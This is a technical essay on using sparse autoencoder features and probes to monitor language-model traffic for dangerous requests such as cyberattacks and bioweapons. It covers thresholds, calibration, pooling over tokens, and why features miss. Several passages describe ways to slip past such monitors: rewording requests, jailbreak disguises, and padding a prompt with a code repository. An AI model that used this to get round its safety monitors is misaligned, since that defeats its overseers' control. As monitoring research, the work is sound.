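In the example, the operator should lower the threshold to the middle value if $C$ is above about 28, and to zero if $C$ is above about 1,270. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds by weighting a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, this weighting still treats each missed attack as much worse than a false alarm. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, so the operator in the example should choose the middle threshold.

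### What a smooth curve is good for

A score is calibrated if it matches the probability of danger, so that 30% of the texts with a score of 0.3 are dangerous. The curve $p(a)$ converts feature activations into such scores, and estimating it from limited data is practical if it is smooth. For example, if activations of 5.8 and 6.2 carry similar risks, the operator can estimate the risk at 6 from labelled texts on both sides. If the curve were jagged, the operator would need enough dangerous examples at each activation level, and dangerous examples are scarce.

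Risk levels allow graded responses. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a probe's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges those in between. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, a probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude's traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system refused only 0.05%. Flagging on any activation, as in the bottom row of the table, would send a smaller share to a better judge, 2% of the traffic, along with 90 of the 100 dangerous prompts. That makes it practical as a first stage, though it would block far too many prompts if used alone.

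A gradual curve also limits the damage when activations shift a little. Suppose some change in how people write lowers every activation by 0.5, and prompts that used to be just above the threshold now pass. If the curve is gradual and the threshold sits where the risk is 10%, roughly one in ten of those prompts is dangerous. If the curve jumps from 1% to 90% at the threshold, nearly all of them are. (A jump is harmless when few texts of either kind have activations anywhere near it, because the operator can then put the threshold in the middle of the gap.)

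Larger shifts are a problem for any curve. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), which studies internal readouts of harmfulness, distinguishes three things that can fail when the inputs change: the ranking of harmful above harmless texts, the numerical meaning of the score, and a threshold chosen earlier. In its tests, the score's meaning and the threshold could fail even when the ranking held. A change in the base rate explained only part of the shift in thresholds, so recalculating $p(a)$ for a new base rate doesn't fully correct the problem.

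*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on new harmless text. Calibration may not transfer because operators often set thresholds on curated harmless prompts, which can differ substantially from what real users type. In a severe case from *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes scored 70 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests. At thresholds chosen on broader data, each probe left between one and 22 of the 70 harmless requests unflagged, though the probes still ranked the harmful request in a pair higher 83% to 93% of the time. These results come from probes and other readouts that researchers fitted to harm labels. An SAE feature isn't fitted to harm labels, but its operator still has to choose $t$ on some sample of text.

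### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. An operator who can flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic uses only the first thousandth of that range. A monitor that catches no dangerous prompts in that part of the range could still have an AUROC of 0.999. In the million-prompt example, the feature has an AUROC of about 0.95 if prompts within each band count as ties, but the only threshold with tolerable precision misses 60% of the dangerous prompts.

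Real monitors show the same gap. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors on 15 open models with a set of reworded prompts. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. The median results for three monitors were:

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
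|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small network reading a numerical summary of the text | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta | 0.811 | 39.5% |

They are indistinguishable by AUROC, but the last catches a quarter more harmful prompts than the first. The activation monitors all had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on test prompts similar to the training data, so those results would not have alerted an operator to this difference.

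*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports larger gaps. On a set of high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined activations with features of the wording reached an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the cases it should have flagged at a threshold meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%. In a test of software agents exposed to malicious instructions hidden in tool results, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases with the same 5% limit on false alarms.

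At the setting where the probe detected nothing, it also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the test as having insufficient support. The result is stronger evidence that a cautiously chosen threshold can be useless than that the probe would be useless at an actual false-alarm rate of 5%.

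A probe's AUROC can fall while its detection rate at a chosen threshold rises. When Gao retrained a refusal-predicting probe to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and came from a test set he had already inspected. A version aimed at 5% did worse.

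Very low false-alarm rates are also expensive to verify. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, they need

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, $m$ is 59 for a 5% rate, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 300,000 for 0.001%, the rate of the high threshold in the million-prompt example. The cases have to be independent, so a thousand passages from one textbook count as fewer than a thousand cases. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to certify even a 10% rate, and the procedure returned no threshold.

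### From tokens to texts

A feature has one activation per token, but the verdict concerns a whole text. Pooling turns the many activations into one score. With $f_j$ for the feature's activation at token $j$ of a text with $n$ tokens, the three simplest choices are

$$S_{\text{last}} = f_n, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_j f_j$$

The basic alarm flags a text if the feature's activation on any token exceeds $t$, so it depends only on the maximum activation. Suppose the feature has an activation of 20 on one token of a 2,000-token text and 0 on all the others. The maximum is 20, the mean is 0.01, and the last value is 0 unless the active token comes last.

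Reading only the last token has some justification, because its activation includes information from earlier tokens. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes that information as compressed and filtered, and pooling across tokens recovers signal that no single position keeps. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests ways to detect made-up claims in answers, averaging over the answer beat reading one position in all 28 combinations of model and layer. Results also depend on which token counts as "last". When Mishra and colleagues moved one monitor from the end of the user's request to the end of the fixed markers that follow it, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 23% to 44%, although the second reading largely tracks the model's own decision to refuse.

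For a linear probe, averaging the scores across tokens gives the same result as scoring the model's average activation. This doesn't generally hold for an SAE feature, because the encoder applies a ReLU. If a feature's raw score is 20 at one token and $-1$ at 99 others, the mean of the feature activations is 0.2. Running the encoder on the model's average activation gives a raw score of $-0.79$, which the ReLU sets to zero.

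The maximum doesn't dilute a brief signal, but it gives every extra token a chance to raise a false alarm. Let the chance that a harmless token exceeds the threshold be 1 in 10,000. If tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of 2,000 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 18\%$$

To hold the rate at 0.1% per text, the operator would need a rate of about one in two million per token.

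Tokens in a text aren't independent, since they share a subject and each activation draws on earlier ones. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in two small open models. After an SAE feature fired, the model's activations at later tokens stayed closer than usual to the feature's direction, though how long this lasted varied widely between features. The effect faded faster in text spliced from unrelated documents, so part of it comes from a document's continuity.

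False firings that arrive in clusters affect fewer texts. If they came in runs of ten at the same overall rate, about 2% of 2,000-token texts would contain a false firing. According to Gao, however the firings depend on one another, the chance that a text contains at least one lies between the per-token chance $p$ and $np$, here 0.01% and 20%. The 18% figure, which assumes independent firings, is therefore close to the worst case. Even an average of 2% can be intolerable for some users, such as a virologist whose documents might set off the alarm almost every time.

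Kramár and colleagues show how badly pooling can fail on long inputs. They trained probes and set thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, close to a million tokens long.

| Score for the whole prompt | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe's scores | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
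| Maximum of a linear probe's moving average | 1.0% | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Maximum over weighted averages of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

The mean diluted the attack's signal with harmless code, while the 20 maxima caught every attack but also flagged most harmless prompts. The probes differ in more than their pooling, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, and a threshold set on long prompts would have reduced the 82%. Learned weights alone didn't solve the problem. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts.

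The two compromises in the table average over a short stretch and then take the maximum. The moving average starts at zero and updates at each token:

$$E_j = \alpha\, s_j + (1 - \alpha)\, E_{j-1}$$

Here $s_j$ is the probe's score at token $j$, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores because one token with a spuriously high value could otherwise flag an entire exchange. They expect harmful content to produce consistent evidence over consecutive tokens. With a threshold of 11, a single score of 20 among zeros raises the smoothed score only to 10, so the exchange passes. Four scores of 12 in a row bring the smoothed score to 6, 9, 10.5 and then 11.25, which raises the alarm. Smoothing suits a probe trained for the purpose, but it could lose real detections from an SAE feature that fires at scattered positions.

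Training on long prompts also worked for Kramár and colleagues, at 22 times the cost. An operator with a single SAE feature has nothing to train, but could run it on harmless texts of different lengths and set a higher threshold for longer ones. However, the user controls the length, so someone whose request narrowly exceeds the threshold could raise it by pasting a code repository in front of the request.

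## How often features miss

Researchers can't measure a feature's sensitivity by rating only texts on which it fired. They need texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fired on them. If they search ordinary text, they have to recognise the concept without relying on the feature, and they may find few examples if the concept is rare. If they write the texts themselves or have a language model do it, they get only the versions of the concept that they or the model produce.

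### Starting from the concept

Besides this sampling problem, Templeton and colleagues gave another reason for not rigorously measuring sensitivity in Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features may represent something narrower than their top examples suggest, and such features would not respond reliably to texts chosen to fit their labels. The researchers expect this problem to get worse as concepts become more abstract.

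"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a basic check of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The test used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in about half a dozen languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The feature fired strongly on every sentence and had the highest average activation of all features each time. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the English name. But these were easy cases, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article names and defines its subject. Even if the sentences had been a random sample of texts about the bridge, six hits out of six would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 39% (at 95% confidence).

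Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson published a larger test in Anthropic's research notes. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant each was to the four concepts highlighted in the earlier paper. They counted a feature as detecting its concept if it was active on any token of the snippet, the most lenient rule an alarm could use. The sample contained too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the snippets where their concept was present, even when Claude rated the concept as highly relevant.

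The features missed texts that were clearly on topic. The brain sciences feature did not activate on a passage about proteins that inhibit nerve fibre growth, though Claude had given the passage a 10. The tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit feature missed a question about tunnel-boring machines.

To check whether other features would have done better, the researchers counted how many snippets each feature fired on among those rated 9 or 10. The three highlighted features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10%, far behind the best. A feature for the history of tourist attractions fired on all of these snippets, but missed some when the researchers included lower ratings. For brain sciences, the most responsive feature seemed to track descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and for transit, the researchers could not interpret the most responsive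 feature. So an operator who chooses a feature for its sensitivity may end up monitoring a different topic. Picking the best of a million features on one sample also favours features that did well on that sample by chance.

The team asks readers to treat these notes like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The concepts were also loosely worded, and the researchers conclude that their labels don't describe the features perfectly. A feature for a narrow part of neuroscience might detect that part reliably and still do badly in this test. But an alarm that relies on the label misses the same texts whether the label or the feature is at fault.

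### Starting from the feature

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure sensitivity without using feature labels, which avoids the problem of bad labels. They run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through a language model and collect 15 excerpts where a feature fires, each including the ten tokens before and after. Ten excerpts contain the feature's strongest activations, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation strength. They then give the excerpts, with the firing tokens marked, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new ones that share their consistent traits and vary in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new excerpts on which it fires.

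In early trials, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature. The new excerpts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. This fits Anthropic's experience that a label can be much broader than its feature.

The main test used an SAE with about 1 million features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped a feature if they could not find 15 excerpts where it fired, or if it stopped firing on more than a tenth of its excerpts once these were cut to about 21 tokens. The remaining features are therefore fairly common and need little context to fire.

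Most of the features scored well on an automated test of interpretability, which checks whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict where the feature fires. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (1.7%) at 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so clear top examples are only weak evidence that a feature rarely misses.

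A sensitivity above 0.5 is still a low standard for an alarm, and ten excerpts per feature are too few to show that a feature meets a high one. A feature that fires on all ten could still miss up to 26% of such texts, at 95% confidence. The study can therefore identify features that are clearly unfit for an alarm, but it can't confirm that a feature has a sensitivity of 99%.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written poor imitations, which a good feature should ignore. To test this, annotators compared 102 excerpts with real examples of the same features, without knowing where each excerpt came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated excerpts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 excerpts that had activated it. As a control, the annotators also saw 16 excerpts written for other features, and rated all of them unrelated or only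 weakly related.

This answers most of the objection. Even if the feature was right to ignore the other 21% of missed excerpts, the sensitivity of a feature that missed five excerpts out of ten would only rise from 50% to about 56%. Some misses come from the test itself. In about 30% of the generated excerpts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and misses were more common when this lead-in was short. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and short lead-ins may explain three of them.

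Tian and colleagues repeated the measurement on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a dictionary width of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1 million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in seven types of SAE with smaller dictionaries. This is a drawback of using a larger SAE to get a feature for a narrow danger.

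The averages apply only to features that passed the filters. The filters removed a larger share of features from wider SAEs, 51% at 65,000 features and 79% at 1 million. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, requiring features to fire on their own shortened excerpts raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. This excluded about 36% of the features, so those features must have averaged roughly 0.55. Many of them may work well on longer text, but the features that passed are not evidence of that.

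### From test excerpts to a monitor

The two studies measured different things, so an average of 0.85 is compatible with features that fail to activate on most relevant snippets. Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature activates on texts like those that already activate it, while Anthropic's researchers tested whether it activates on texts that fit its label. A biological-weapons feature that activates only on news reports about anthrax letters could score perfectly on the first test and still miss a request for a laboratory protocol. An operator who has to detect all forms of a danger needs the second kind of measurement.

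Tian and colleagues also count any activation above zero as a detection. A higher threshold can only lower sensitivity on the same texts, but the study did not use activation strength in its scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. The generated excerpts also mostly imitate examples that activate the feature strongly, so they would rarely include a roundabout request, which might activate it only weakly.

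The study would also have dropped any feature that fired less than about once in 133,000 tokens, because it needed 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens. A feature for detailed instructions on making a weapon may well fire less often than that in ordinary text.

Testing on short excerpts could overstate or understate how well features work in use. The excerpts leave out requests whose danger only becomes clear over a long conversation, but a longer text also gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature missed 15% of mentions independently, it would miss all of them in a text with three mentions only 0.3% of the time. Misses are probably not independent, though, because Anthropic's researchers found whole snippets about a concept on which its feature never fired.

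### What rewording does

A user can rephrase a request, so it matters whether a feature that fires on one wording also fires on another. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured feature sensitivity, which they defined as the chance that a feature active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased.

Rewording a text hardly changed common features, but it often turned off rare ones, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of the model's activations. In the smallest SAE, with 3,072 features, rare features stayed active 65% of the time. In an SAE with 12,288 features that also allowed more of them to be active at once, they stayed active 58.5% of the time, so one rewording turned off a rare feature about four times in ten. Arabic script, at 0.13% of tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues, would be too rare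 for this group, and presumably so would most dangerous topics. Huang and colleagues left features that rare out of the averages because they had too few examples of each.

They also varied the SAE's dictionary width and, separately, the number of features allowed to be active at once. Raising the limit on active features from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues had instead found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. The two studies used SAEs of very different sizes. The rare group also contains different kinds of features at each setting, because features fire more often on average when more of them can be active at once. It is therefore unclear which settings an operator should prefer.

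Unlike the earlier study, the paraphrase study takes activation strength into account. Huang and colleagues sorted active features by how far their score was above the TopK cutoff. A paraphrase silenced 94.1% of those in the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the group furthest above it. Strong activations therefore almost always stay above zero after ordinary rewording. An alarm with a threshold $t$ above zero is easier to silence, since the paraphrase only has to push the activation below $t$. All of these figures cover only texts on which the feature originally fired, so they don't count requests that it missed from the start.

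Someone trying to avoid detection will do more than paraphrase, for example by disguising a request with a jailbreak (a wording designed to get past a model's refusals). *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found that only six of the 25 top-ranked features fired on any harmful request in the training data once a jailbreak disguised it. The paper selected these features using pairs of plain and disguised prompts, so this result does not estimate how often a typical safety feature misses.

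### Single features as concept detectors

Benchmarks for concept detection more closely resemble the operator's situation, because they start from a named concept and test a feature on texts with and without that concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included it. The negative examples were ordinary responses and some deliberately hard cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense. The table gives the AUROC averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

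| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| Best SAE feature, chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Language model asked to rate the concept's presence | 0.929 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |

A feature would score 0.695 if it fired on 39% of the texts that contain the concept and on none of the texts that don't. If it also fired on some texts without the concept, it would need to fire on more than 39% of the texts with it to get the same score.

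Choosing the feature by its performance on labelled examples, rather than by the feature's own label, raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917. Operators should therefore never deploy a feature based on its label alone. But the selection used 144 labelled examples per concept, which makes an SAE much less convenient, and a probe trained on the same examples did slightly better. Counting words did about as well as the selected feature.

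Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE's low score. The automated labels in their list tend to describe individual words and often miss more abstract ideas. The way they built the data may also exaggerate the gap. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones. A detector fitted to these examples could gain accuracy by learning to tell the two models' texts apart, but a feature chosen only by its label could not. This difference between the texts could also help explain why word counts did so well.

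The benchmark includes a more realistic version in which only about 1% of the texts contain the concept. The researchers scored each method by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, at the threshold that maximised it. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, and the labelled SAE features still did poorly.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces SAE features with regions of activation space. On the same benchmark, it also uses labelled examples to pick the best region for each concept. On one layer of the smaller Gemma model, these regions reached a mean AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE features chosen in the same way and about 0.75 for the features with matching labels.

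The concepts in AxBench came from the features' own labels, so each had at least one candidate feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) instead started from an abstract property, whether a question can be answered, and tested how well it could be detected on several datasets. Probes on the raw activations outperformed the SAE features. Dangerous intent is similarly abstract and can take very different forms in chemistry, code and fraud.

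Better labels would not remove all the misses. *SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on synthetic data built so that every concept is a direction. It pairs each SAE feature with the true concept whose direction it matches best, so a misleading label can't lower the score. None of the SAE designs it tested detected the concepts perfectly, and changing the number of active features raised either precision or sensitivity while lowering the other.

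## Why features miss

A feature can miss a dangerous text by activating too weakly to reach the threshold or by not activating at all. Lowering the threshold helps only with weak activation, and most known causes of misses leave the feature completely inactive.

### Absorption

Sometimes a general feature does not activate because a more specific one activates in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption" and trace it to the sparsity penalty. It arises when one concept implies another.

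Suppose that every text about anthrax in the SAE's training data is also about biological weapons. Let $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ be the model's directions for "biological weapon" and "anthrax", perpendicular and of length 1. A text about some other biological weapon has the activation $\mathbf{b}$, and a text about anthrax has $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. An operator would like the SAE to have a feature $B$ that reads $\mathbf{b}$ and a feature $A$ that reads $\mathbf{a}$, with both firing at strength 1 on anthrax texts. That is the case $\delta = 0$ of the following family of encoder and decoder directions:

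$$\mathbf{w}_B = \mathbf{b} - \delta\mathbf{a}, \quad \mathbf{d}_B = \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_A = \mathbf{a}, \quad \mathbf{d}_A = \mathbf{a} + \delta\mathbf{b}$$

On a text about another weapon, $B$ fires at 1 and $A$ is silent, whatever $\delta$ is. On an anthrax text, $A$ fires at 1 and $B$ at $1 - \delta$, and the decoder produces

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{a} + \delta\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$$

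The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer the operator's version. The sparsity penalty on an anthrax text does depend on $\delta$:

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

The penalty falls steadily from $2\lambda$ at $\delta = 0$ to about $1.41\lambda$ at $\delta = 1$. (Chanin and colleagues prove the result for a simpler penalty that ignores the length of $\mathbf{d}_A$, and that penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$.) Training therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the biological-weapons feature doesn't activate on any anthrax text. Its top examples would still all be about biological weapons, so the label would look right.

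Absorption happens only when a specific feature fires in place of the general one, and SAEs mostly have specific features for things that come up often. So the general feature is probably most at risk of not firing on famous examples of the danger, the ones an operator would least expect it to miss.

Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect in a toy setting with four true concepts and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept could occur only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing wherever the specific concept was present. The other two features were unaffected.

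Absorption can also be partial. In another toy run, the researchers let the strength of the general concept vary a little, and its feature then behaved as follows:

| General concept's true strength | Specific concept | General feature's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | present | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | present | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | present | 0.00 |

Here a low threshold would catch some of the misses, and it would catch more if the specific concept didn't always imply the general one. In a run where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still fired at 0.67 when both were present. Anthrax is also a disease of cattle, so the real case may be closer to this run than to the derivation, where the implication always holds.

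To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers chose spelling, because the correct answer is always known. The word "short" implies "starts with S", just as anthrax implied a biological weapon above. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply, and read the activations at that last word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to it. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features identified first letters as well as the probes did. Letter features tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

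One feature seemed to detect words starting with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", even though the S probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

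The researchers then tested whether the model used that component. Zeroing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the S direction from the "short" feature, zeroing that feature no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model still had the information and that the SAE had encoded it in another feature.

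Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, which may help explain why Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity at greater widths. The count is probably too low because it includes a case only if all the main features for the letter are inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. This leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, and these experiments don't show how often absorption affects a feature for weapons or fraud.

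Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to fix this. They are trained to reconstruct each activation several times, first from a small block of features and then from larger blocks that each contain the previous one. If the smallest block has a biological-weapons feature but no anthrax feature, the general feature has to fire on anthrax texts or the reconstruction from that block gets worse. In the toy model of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE's general feature stopped firing when a specific one fired, and the Matryoshka version avoided this.

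*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also substantially reduced absorption and splitting on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, in the standard SAEBench tests, but did not fully remove the faults of SAEs. Less absorption doesn't necessarily make a feature a better detector. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) picked the best single feature for each of 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks. Matryoshka features had an average AUROC of 0.72 on the small open model Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for ordinary TopK features.

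### Splitting

A large SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. If each of the eleven fired on an equal, separate share of texts about the city, an alarm on one of them would miss about 91% of those texts.

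The same may have happened to biological weapons. The smallest SAE has a feature for discussion of biological weapons and warfare. The largest has one for developing biological weapons, and the table in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* lists two related features from the same SAE, one for "biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons" and one for terrorists, rogue groups or states that acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An operator who monitors only one of these three features can't tell from the labels which dangerous requests it will miss.

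Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption when the split follows a distinction that people can recognize. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Combining the two raised the F1 score for "starts with L" by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. An operator who noticed the split could monitor both features.

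Anthropic's researchers found less tidy splits when they tested the brain sciences feature. Another feature seemed to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the first one didn't. They also plotted which snippets activated each of the 50 most responsive features, and the activations fell into bands. This suggests that different kinds of text about one topic activate different sets of features. But the researchers could not account for all the clear instances of a concept, even by combining several features.

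Going back to a smaller SAE would undo some splits, but it would also cover fewer concepts. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in the two larger SAEs, but nothing corresponding to it in that part of the smallest one.

### Concepts without a feature

Some concepts have no feature of their own, so the operator has nothing to threshold. To check for this, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming something and took the five features that fired most strongly on the phrase's last token. Claude described each feature, and a person judged whether any of them was specific to the thing named. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, but even the SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

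Whether a concept has a feature depends largely on how often it occurs. The researchers took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each appeared in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. In all three SAEs, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that still fire at least occasionally. If $q$ is the concept's frequency, the rule is roughly

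$$N_{\text{live}} \approx \frac{1}{q}$$

The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so a concept that occurred around once in 12 million tokens had even odds of having a feature. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need on the order of a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as they had. If the same share of features died in training, the SAE would need nearly 3 billion in total. It would also need roughly proportionally more training data if learning a concept takes a certain number of examples.

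The rule is approximate because it is based on things with one-word names and on word counts that include some errors, such as uses of "lead" that don't refer to the metal. It also gives the point at which a feature has an even chance of existing, and an operator would want to be much surer than that.

Features can miss dangerous knowledge because people rarely write about the details that matter most. They write about biological weapons often enough for the topic to have a feature, and the top examples published for it are general remarks, such as that anthrax is effective or that attacks are hard to detect. They write far less often about a particular step in growing or altering a pathogen, so that step may not have its own feature. The general feature might not fire either, because an expert can ask about the step without mentioning weapons.

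A combination of features might still reveal a rare danger when no single feature does. Templeton and colleagues point out, for example, that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for New York State would together identify New York City.

It is also unclear whether larger SAEs can close the gap. In Anthropic's notes from July 2024, Chris Olah observes that the largest SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Since each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, he infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. He calls the rest "dark matter" and thinks features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to find without a significant breakthrough. According to Templeton and colleagues, finding all the features with current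 methods would take much more compute than training the language model did.

A larger SAE may also not keep the features that a smaller one had. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* searched the features Anthropic had listed for its largest SAE for ones related to 22 safety-related features listed for its smallest. By this count, 7 recurred, including the one for biological weapons. The other 15 didn't, including features for phishing attacks and for steps in building a nuclear weapon, such as enriching uranium. The paper concludes that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that whether a crucial one turns up may depend on the random start of training.

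A commenter objected that the published lists were not exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance that someone with access to Anthropic's feature browser would find counterparts to at least some of the 15. The author agreed that this was plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features, since some of them matched so neatly. The objection seems right. One of the 15 is a feature for betrayal and double-crossing, and the main text of Anthropic's paper describes a feature for treacherous turns in the largest SAE that looks closely related. Seven out of 22 is therefore best read as a minimum, and is weak evidence that the other 15 disappeared.

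### Shrinkage

An SAE can have the right feature and still report too low an activation for it. Take a concept that is present at strength $s$ and a feature whose direction matches it perfectly and has length 1. If no other feature is involved, the part of the loss that depends on the feature activation $f$ is

$$(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept at strength 8 gives an activation of 7, and a concept at strength 0.8 gives an activation of 0. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of activations, lowers them in this way because a small reduction in $f$ near the best fit barely increases the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit.

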